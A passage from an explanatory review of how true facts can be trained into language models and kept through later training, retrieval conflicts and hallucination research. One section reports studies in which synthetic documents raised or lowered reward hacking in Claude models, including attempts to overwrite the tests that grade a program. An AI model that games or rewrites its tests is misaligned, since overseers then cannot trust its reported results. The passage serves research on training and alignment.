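These movements mostly cancel if the errors on the new facts point in different directions, but if the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, they add up and push the answer to every old fact towards that part.

For instance, the model might score the answers to an old fact at 5 for Boston, which is correct, 2 for Chicago and 1 for Paris. If the new answers are all European cities, training might add 6 to the score of every European city. Paris then wins with 7, but Boston still outranks Chicago, so the model has kept the information that distinguishes the old fact. At the lowest point of the collapse, the model still ranked the right answer to most facts in set A first among the answers in that set's half of the vocabulary.

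The recovery depends on a rescaling step that keeps the length of each vector constant. As the shared shift grows, the part of the vector that identifies an individual fact shrinks. At first this does not harm the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, a large shift interferes with them, so training reduces the shift and the old facts become available again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline.

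When Palit and colleagues removed the shift, the transformer trained on biographies no longer showed the collapse, which confirmed that the shift causes it. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts. This is stronger evidence of lost access than a leftover probability, because the model recovered the answers without being shown the old facts again. A single test after training on a narrow topic can therefore exaggerate how much a model has lost.

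### Mixing old facts into new training

Replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new data, is the oldest and simplest protection. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, it reduced the final loss and helped restore damaged knowledge, but it did not prevent the initial collapse.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why replay works. It analyses a one-layer transformer in which each token, such as a person's first name, adds to the scores of the answers it has appeared with. Without replay, these associations move towards the frequencies in the new text, whatever the model learned before, and the old facts eventually disappear.

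Regularisation is another common defence. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier:

L = L_new + (k/2) Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the old value of weight i, ωᵢ is an estimate of its importance, and k sets the strength of the penalty. According to the theory, the penalty slows forgetting but doesn't change how much the model eventually forgets. This assumes that some of the weights supporting an old fact will always get a low importance. The claim can't hold for every penalty, since a very strong one on all the weights would prevent learning. In the team's experiment with one widely used penalty, the model forgot more slowly but ended up at the same level.

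Replay changes the end point. If new text makes up a share α of the training data, the answers associated with a token tend towards

(1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies

Suppose the old text always links a surname to statistics and the new text always links it to law. Training on the new text alone reduces the association with statistics to zero. If 10 per cent of the training text is replayed old text, the association settles at 10 per cent, and the model can then use the rest of a person's name to choose between the two subjects. Coverage matters as well as quantity, since replaying one biography of each person preserved more than replaying two biographies each for half the people.

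Developers often lack the original training data, so Wang and colleagues had the old model write the replay text, prompting it with the snippets of the new text that receive the most attention. In a 160-million-weight model with its first six layers frozen, making 10 per cent of the data replay preserved 21.6 per cent of the old biographical answers exactly, compared with 3.9 per cent when the snippets were random. Raising replay to half the data preserved 33.9 per cent. In another test, a larger model trained on a billion tokens of legal text scored 42.5 per cent on non-legal MMLU questions with replay and 23.6 per cent without it, about what guessing would give.

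A true fact is more likely to survive later training if it is well known, because later training text will often repeat it, whereas an obscure fact gets no such replay. If a verified fact corrects a popular error, ordinary web text may repeat the error instead, as may replay text written by a model from before the correction. The safest course is to include the verified facts themselves in every later round of training, in varied wordings.

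### Training on the model's own answers

In the 20-fact experiment, on-policy distillation preserved more than distillation on the teacher's answers, possibly because training on text close to the model's own requires smaller changes to the weights.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested on-policy distillation with true facts that were new to the model. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training data ended. Their indirect questions did not mention the facts needed to answer them. For example, one asked which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

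| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| On-policy distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The distilled model thus learned real events well enough to use them. In a separate experiment, a model learned to use software tools, answer science questions and reason about medical cases, one after the other. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with on-policy distillation, but lost them with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers did not train the disaster model further, so they did not test whether those facts would last. On-policy distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computing as fine-tuning and did worse in a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to serve as the teacher.

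On-policy training does not always protect earlier learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer and supplies a target for every token. The paper reports that SDPO caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores whole answers.

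In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With SDPO and a fixed teacher, accuracy in mathematics reached 56.4 per cent but fell to 34.4 by the end, while accuracy in tool use ended at 9.9. When the teacher's weights gradually followed the student's, the model collapsed at the third stage. Models trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category. A teacher that follows its student can acquire the student's errors, and training the student on that teacher's targets at every token can then reinforce them. For verified facts, this is a reason to keep the teacher stable and to give it the checked statement each time.

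Developers can also combine on-policy text with replay. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the current model answers a small number of old prompts, a scoring rule removes bad answers, and the rest go into the next round of training. This reduced forgetting, although plain replay was already hard to beat. The paper attributes the method's success mainly to the text being the model's own, but replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than plain replay, which suggests that correctness is just as necessary.

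### Changing fewer weights

If forgetting comes from interference, a model could store each new fact in weights that its other knowledge seldom uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, and the model reads only a few slots for each token.

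Training every slot that a new fact activates still caused forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore ranked slots by a formula from document search:

score = (share of the current reads that go to this slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot used in all of them scores zero, since log(1001/1001) = 0. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-ranked slots, which in the main test meant 500 at a time.

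The model learned 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz in sequence, each written as a statement with paraphrases. Its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent after LoRA training and 89 per cent after full fine-tuning. Since the quiz facts were real, this is good evidence that developers can add true statements with little damage to other knowledge, at least in a small model.

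The main obstacle is that most models have no such memory. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory modules to an existing Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the model then learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Sparse changes also protect the facts only if later training is sparse too, so a developer who fine-tunes all the weights in the usual way could still disturb them.

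### From documents to a finished assistant

A harder test for facts trained into a base model is post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn it into an assistant. Facts can clearly survive this, because most of what an assistant knows comes from pretraining. It is less certain that facts from a small set of added documents will last as well. The largest experiments on this question used documents about how AI systems behave, and measured the model's behaviour rather than its recall of individual facts.

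In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of documents claimed that Anthropic's model Claude often does this, and the other claimed that it never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. In Claude Haiku, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent, and the second lowered it from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent.

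Realistic post-training almost entirely removed the most harmful effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program. Some milder effects remained but were much weaker. More of them survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning, probably because reinforcement learning uses text that the model produces. In a further experiment, supervised training first reduced reward-seeking to very low levels. The researchers then rewarded hacking in a simple environment, and models trained on the documents that favoured hacking showed much more reward-seeking than the others. The documents still influenced the models after their visible effects had faded, much as a model can retain a fact it can no longer access. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

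*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a more lasting effect. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on text that included about 1 per cent synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in risky situations. The models then chose between a good and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. Before post-training, models trained with the documents chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for those trained without them. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the shares were 9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without.

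Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, the models made harmful choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents appeared throughout. A developer with verified facts might likewise be able to add them late. But the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and the test scenarios closely resembled the documents.

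OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test that addressed both limitations. The company trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Other runs used documents about badly behaved AI systems or no extra documents. On multiple-choice scenarios like those in the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. In ordinary conversations and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, good and bad documents made no consistent difference.

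These results are only indirect evidence about facts. Post-training often aims to change how an assistant behaves but seldom concerns facts such as oven temperatures or melting points, so a fact might survive it better than a behavioural tendency does. Facts could still fail in a similar way if the model kept recalling them for questions that resemble the documents but stopped using them in other tasks.

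Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied individual claims more directly, using a method they call grafting. They trained a base model on synthetic documents, recorded the resulting weight change Δ, and added it to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_assistant − θ_base)

The right-hand side resembles training on the documents first and post-training afterwards, except that the two weight changes are calculated separately. For five false claims in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, belief scored 82 out of 100 after grafting, compared with 93 when the researchers trained the assistant on the documents directly. The weight change from existing post-training therefore did not cancel most of the belief. Real post-training would start from the altered weights, so it could still produce a different weight change.

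With grafting, facts do not have to survive later training, because a developer can save Δ and add it again to each later version of the same model. In the OLMo 3 family of open models, grafting's advantages over training the assistant directly held after each of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The developer would still need to test the facts in each new version, since its weights may have moved away from those for which Δ was calculated.

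## Stored facts against contrary information in the prompt

A model's answer depends on the prompt as well as on the facts trained into it, and the two can conflict. For example, a user may paste in a cake recipe with a mistaken oven temperature of 450°F, or a search tool may return an outdated web page.

### Weighing a prior against a document

Probability theory has a standard rule for combining the two. If A is the stored answer, B is the answer in the document and D is the document itself, then

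log [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The first term on the right is the factual prior in log-odds. The second is the evidence, which compares how probable such a document would be if A were true versus if B were true. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses this rule to model how a language model's behaviour changes as its prompt grows.

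Suppose a recipe that gives 450°F would be 50 times as likely to turn up if that were the right temperature. One model favours 350°F over 450°F by 20 to 1, and another, after training, by 200 to 1. In natural logarithms, the recipe subtracts 3.9 from both priors:

- Weak prior: 3.0 − 3.9 = −0.9, which is 2.5 to 1 in favour of 450°F.
- Strong prior: 5.3 − 3.9 = 1.4, which is 4 to 1 in favour of 350°F.

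The same recipe changes the first model's answer but not the second's.

This is an idealisation, because nothing makes a language model give each term its proper weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far real models depart from it. They recorded how probable a model found various answers to a problem, then gave it a wrong answer as either a user's statement or the output of a tool such as a calculator. To the results they fitted

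final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + effect of the message

where w would be 1 under the standard rule. In nine models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its own prior too little weight. If w is 0.4, a prior of 200 to 1 counts as only about 8 to 1 and the recipe wins after all. To withstand it, the prior would have to be about 18,000 to 1.

In all nine models, the weight w was lower when the wrong answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Web pages usually reach a model through a search tool, so stored facts may count for less against web pages than against users' claims. The models were calculating answers rather than recalling facts, although w was similarly low in word problems, logic and physics.

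Models were also much more likely to accept errors they already tended to make. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4 per cent of the time when the prompt proposed it, but comparable wrong answers only 6.4 per cent of the time. Verified facts that correct common errors are therefore especially vulnerable to documents that repeat those errors, because the model may already tend to make the same errors.

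### From ClashEval to newer models

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) made an early systematic measurement, *ClashEval*, of how models respond when a document contradicts their stored facts. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, first without a document and then with one in which they had altered the answer by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replaced names with slightly different or absurd ones.

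One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20. It answered 30 when given the correct document and 45 when given one altered to that figure, but it went back to 20 when the figure in the document was 300. In general, models followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own.

When its own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o still adopted the document's answer 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent for Claude Opus. A model's confidence in its own answer helped only moderately. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that answer's probability made the model 1 to 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document.

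*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 3,629 questions about dated events. Lai and Huang wrote a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each question, and told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge. The table shows how often models adopted the false passage's answer for events before and after their training data ended.

| Model | Earlier events (%) | Later events (%) |
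|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9 | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 94.1 |

The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but a similar gap appears among the questions about earlier events. DeepSeek V3 adopted the false answer on 91.6 per cent of the questions it could not answer unaided and, judging from its overall rate, on about 63 per cent of those it could.

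How the conflict arises can matter more than how strongly the model has stored the fact. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 facts, grouped by the subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. When a false sentence preceded the question, GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4 per cent of the time, and fame made almost no difference. When the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, it followed the false sentence for 94.6 per cent of obscure facts but only 71.0 per cent of famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick's corresponding rates were 84.6 and 53.8 per cent. Some of this difference probably arises because the models more often lacked the obscure facts, which the main analysis did not control for.

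Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. But when told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8 per cent. The log-odds account leaves out the effect of instructions. A model may treat a sentence in the prompt as a premise it must accept, and then the strength of its prior hardly matters.

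Telling a model to check a passage's reliability can also make its answers worse. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or decline to answer. For earlier events, the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers rose from 33.9 to 87.0 per cent. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent, mostly because it declined to answer. A prompt that instead warned of misleading passages and told the model to put its own knowledge first recovered 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced.

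All of these facts came from pretraining. The claim that deliberately trained-in facts would behave like famous ones is an inference, but it fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that facts implanted with synthetic documents mostly survived debate.

### Which components carry each answer

Models use partly different components to answer from stored facts and from the prompt. Jeripity Venkata describes work by Jin and colleagues, who in 2024 identified attention heads that mainly retrieve stored facts and others that mainly bring in information from the prompt, though a head can do both. He also cites Sun and colleagues, who found that models sometimes fail to use a document because MLP layers add too much stored knowledge, and sometimes because attention heads lose what they had copied from the text.

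Kawada and Kellis traced a supplied answer through an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model by replacing activations either where the answer appeared in the prompt or where the model was about to reply. Activations at the answer controlled the outcome in the early layers, and those at the point of reply took over about 79 per cent of the way through the layers. In a Qwen model of the same size, the change came at 81 per cent.

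The supplied answer won mainly by rising in rank. On a logarithmic scale, its rise was nine times as large as the correct answer's fall. When the researchers cut the path from the prompt, the supplied answer fell back towards its original level. The document had therefore outweighed the model's own ranking without erasing it, much as some weight edits suppress an old fact. The rise also depended on what the text claimed. When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama's acceptance of it fell from 85.7 to 33.1 per cent.

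### The cost of resisting correction

A strong prior makes a stored fact hard to override, whether or not it is still true. Hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and denied any invasion. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* adds that ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion partly on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, while Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

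ChatGPT may have erred here mainly because it didn't search, but a strong prior could cause the same mistake even after a search. Suppose a model favours "Maduro is in office" by 200 to 1 and reads a news report that counts 50 to 1 against it. The model still favours its stored answer by 4 to 1. A second, independent report of equal strength should bring the evidence to 2,500 to 1 and reverse the answer. But Kawada and Kellis found that a second message agreeing with the first moved models less than the first had, so real models may need more reports than the rule implies.

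Gradual changes are harder to notice than sudden events such as the capture of a president. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model that based health guidance on outdated, less protective thresholds without indicating that they might have changed. Anyone who trains a verified fact of this kind into a model also becomes responsible for noticing when it is out of date.

Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off. They had GPT-4o answer with and without the document, compared its confidence in each answer with its usual confidence, and kept the answer that ranked higher. Across all the conflicts, errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4 to 10.7 per cent, while errors from rejecting a right one rose from 2.1 to 8.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent, but half of these documents were wrong. If most documents were reliable, the same rule could cause more errors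 than it prevented.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed policy can suit every use. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. If a share π of documents is right, a policy that takes no account of π has an expected score of

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

which is a straight line between its score when every document is right and its score when every document is wrong. In their tests, multiplied by 100, methods that follow documents typically scored about 70 at one end and −65 at the other. Such a method scores 56.5 if nine documents in ten are right, but −31 if only one in four is. A method that answered from the model's memory scored close to zero at both ends. A prior trained into the weights is equally fixed, unless the model has also learned to judge how reliable its sources are.

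Legitimate fiction and hypothetical questions raise a similar difficulty. A novelist may want a story in which cakes bake at 450°F, and a teacher may ask what would follow if gravity obeyed a different law. The models that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted such premises when told to use only the document. *Task Matters* (2025), however, found that models did worse when a passage contradicted their stored knowledge, even in tasks that called for the passage alone. Training could worsen this if it taught models to defend a fact in every setting.

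A model can learn to use documents better without losing much of its stored knowledge. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a Qwen model on questions about real documents with altered names and numbers, so that it had to rely on the text. The model's score on a test of learning from long documents rose from 13.7 to 22.8 per cent, while its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9 to 18.7 per cent. Further reinforcement learning raised the scores to 24.6 and 20.4 per cent.

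### Keeping facts outside the main weights

Since facts change, an operator may prefer to store them somewhere easier to correct. The usual method is retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. Another is a separate memory model that the main model can query. A third is a lookup memory, also called conditional memory, which is a large table of vectors indexed by short sequences of tokens. When one of these sequences appears in the text, the model adds the matching vector to its computation.

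| Where the facts are | Updating | Checking the source | Combining facts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Train or edit again | No link to a source | Possible after varied training | Outdated answer, often without warning |
| Searchable documents | Replace the document | The user can open it | Needs a search that finds every fact | Wrong or missing document |
| Memory model | Retrain the smaller model | No link unless training includes one | Training can cover links between documents | Wrong reply from the memory model |
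| Lookup memory | Replace entries, if each fact has its own | Needs a separate record | Left to the main model | Wrong entry or no match |

Retrieval has the clearest advantage when facts need updating, as it did in the tests by Thede and colleagues. In those tests, it was weak on questions that combined two facts.

Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed the memory model in *MEMO* partly to solve this problem. Another language model extracts facts from a collection of documents, merges related ones and rewrites them as questions that make sense on their own. It then adds questions that link several documents, and the memory model trains on the whole set. To answer a user, the main model splits the request into smaller questions, sends them to the memory model and uses the replies to work out an answer. The main model's weights never change, so it loses nothing it had already learned, and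 a query takes the same amount of computation however large the collection is.

Some of the difficulties remain with a separate memory model, which can itself forget when it learns an update. Quek and colleagues leave document identifiers out of its training questions, so it does not learn where a fact came from. Its replies enter the main model's prompt, where, like a retrieved page, they have to outweigh any outdated answer in the main model's weights.

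Researchers have so far used lookup memories mainly to improve general performance. Higher benchmark scores do not show that an operator can correct a fact by changing a single entry, especially if the main weights also store the old version.

Retrieval can fail badly. In May 2024 Google's search summaries, drawing on a forum joke and a satirical article, advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran cite a finding that 57 per cent of web queries return paragraphs that contradict one another. More recent checks have had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the company NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models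 repeated false claims circulating online, even after it had published corrections.

### Stored knowledge as a check on retrieval

These failures support the main reply to the case for retrieval, that a model needs some knowledge of its own to recognise a bad document. The gap between earlier and later events in FutureBench is good evidence for this. Pham and Tran also built a system that weighs a model's knowledge against a document. It beat every other method they tried when the model knew the subject and the document was unreliable. But on questions about housing law, where the model was wrong 60 per cent of the time, the system scored 2.0, while simply reading the document scored 11.4.

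But a model can have the knowledge and not use it. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic problems, each with a proposed solution that broke at least one of the stated conditions. When asked to check these solutions, with room to write out their reasoning, eleven of the models rejected at least 90 per cent of them. When asked to solve the problem with the same solution in the prompt, all twelve adopted it at least 93 per cent of the time. One Qwen model rejected every bad solution when checking but adopted every one when solving. On the study's science tasks, most models wrote very little reasoning before answering, even when they had room for more. Gemma 4 was the exception, and it adopted wrong answers 45 per cent of the time when its reasoning was short but 21 per cent when it was long.

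Having a model write down what it knows before it reads a document seems to matter a great deal. Pham and Tran found that a Qwen model answered only 8.2 per cent of questions correctly after reading a wrong document, though it could answer all of them unaided. When their system had the model write down what it knew first, estimated how reliable each note was and supplied the notes with the document, the figure rose to 67.0 per cent. For a Llama model it rose from 12.0 to 32.2 per cent.

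Facts stored in a model's weights can be used to check retrieved text, provided that the system gets the model's answer before showing it the document. This works better for stable facts, such as melting points and baking temperatures, than for the names of office-holders, where an outdated stored fact would count as evidence against a correct document.

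## Whether learning facts makes a model more truthful in general

Someone who trains checked facts into a model may hope that the model also becomes more truthful about everything else. "More truthful" could mean that the model has learned more facts, that its answers match what it has learned, or that it doesn't guess when it hasn't learned the answer. A model can improve in any one of these ways without improving in the others.

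Suppose three imaginary models have to say at what temperature ethanol boils. The right answer is about 78°C.

| Model | Has it stored the fact? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | "100°C", because the user suggested it |
| B | No | "90°C", which is a guess |
| C | No | "I don't know" |

All three models score zero on an accuracy test. Training in the boiling point of ethanol would help B and C, but B would still output a made-up boiling point for the next liquid whose boiling point it had not learned. Model A, like the models with hidden knowledge, already stores the fact and needs training that makes it output what it has stored.

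### What unfamiliar facts do to other answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether learning new facts helps a model answer other questions correctly. The facts were real ones from Wikidata, so the results apply to true statements without extrapolating from false ones. They asked a PaLM 2 model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

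The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. They did little harm while it had learned only a few of them, but as it learned more, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy, in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a fraction of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 per cent when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4 per cent when it has learned the unknown half too.

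The harm also extended to kinds of question absent from the training set, where the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where certain places are could thus cause errors about who founded an organisation. In the worst case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts, for 50 passes. It then answered correctly only 55.8 per cent of the questions that it had always got right before training, compared with 95.6 per cent when they stopped training early.

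Training on known facts had the opposite effect. The best training set, made up of facts the model had previously answered correctly only some of the time, raised overall accuracy to 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for facts it had always got right. This is the study's closest result to a general gain from training on true facts, and it seems to come from better use of what the model had already stored.

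Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoids most of the damage, but then the model doesn't learn those facts, which defeats the purpose. The study also covered only one model and short questions.

### What later work confirmed and repaired

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, confirmed the effect but found that the overall share of unknown facts is not the best predictor of it. They trained models on facts about invented people, each with four attributes, such as a university and a subject of study. When every training example of one attribute was new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for other people fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata.

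Keeping some familiar examples of the same attribute made the damage much smaller, even with the same number of new facts. The study traced part of the problem to attention, since models trained on new facts attended less to the person's name in the question. Training on a small amount of familiar material at the end restored this attention and removed much of the harm. When verified facts are added on a subject that is new to a model, mixing in facts of the same kind that it already knows should therefore reduce the damage.

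In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result in three newer models and repaired most of the damage. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones.

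For the repair, they first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy as a teacher. They then continued with both kinds of fact, minimising

L = L_new + λ KL( p_teacher ‖ p_student )

The teacher keeps the student's probabilities close to what they were before training on the new facts. It sees no extra text, unlike the teacher in context distillation. With this method, accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the teacher. On ordinary instruction data, the method reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less.

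Researchers had offered two main explanations for the original result. One is that fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, and the other is that new facts interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested these by teaching a model which country each of many invented places is in. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 with the codes. A habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so this is strong evidence for interference. But the test used only one kind of fact, and a guessing habit could still contribute to errors on unrelated questions.

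The harm that Gekhman and colleagues found is therefore avoidable. But avoiding it only preserves what a model already knew, and none of these studies found that learning unfamiliar true facts made a model more accurate about other things.

### Why models guess

A model also needs some reason to say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false answers unavoidable and that the usual tests then reward models for giving them. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

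Their argument about pretraining starts from the fact that any language model can also serve as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is small, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small too. If the training text gives no clue to someone's birthday, no classifier can pick out the right date, and the model must sometimes produce a wrong one.

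When facts follow no pattern, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know". Checking every statement in a corpus therefore won't stop a model from inventing facts the corpus leaves out. Repeating a verified fact in many documents prevents errors about that fact, but not about related ones.

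This applies only to models whose probabilities match their training text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent anything. Later training could make a language model more likely to say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

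p − L(1 − p)

points for answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For a model that is 40 per cent sure, the sums are:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Answer only if more likely to be right than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | 75% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, more than three-quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors but scored slightly lower for accuracy.

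The arithmetic is indisputable, but it is unclear how much of the guessing in today's models comes from competition over such scores, and the researchers did not measure this. They propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when doing so is harmless and hold back otherwise.

### Training a model to decline

The simplest way to teach a model not to guess is to change its training answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers their model did not already know with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36 per cent.

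Reinforcement learning can directly train a model to decline a question rather than answer it wrongly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Its training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If the group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average is −0.5, so training favours declining. If both scored −1, neither would beat the average and the model would not learn to prefer declining. When most attempts are right, declining scores below the average and training discourages it.

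The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, answering without documents.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
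| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

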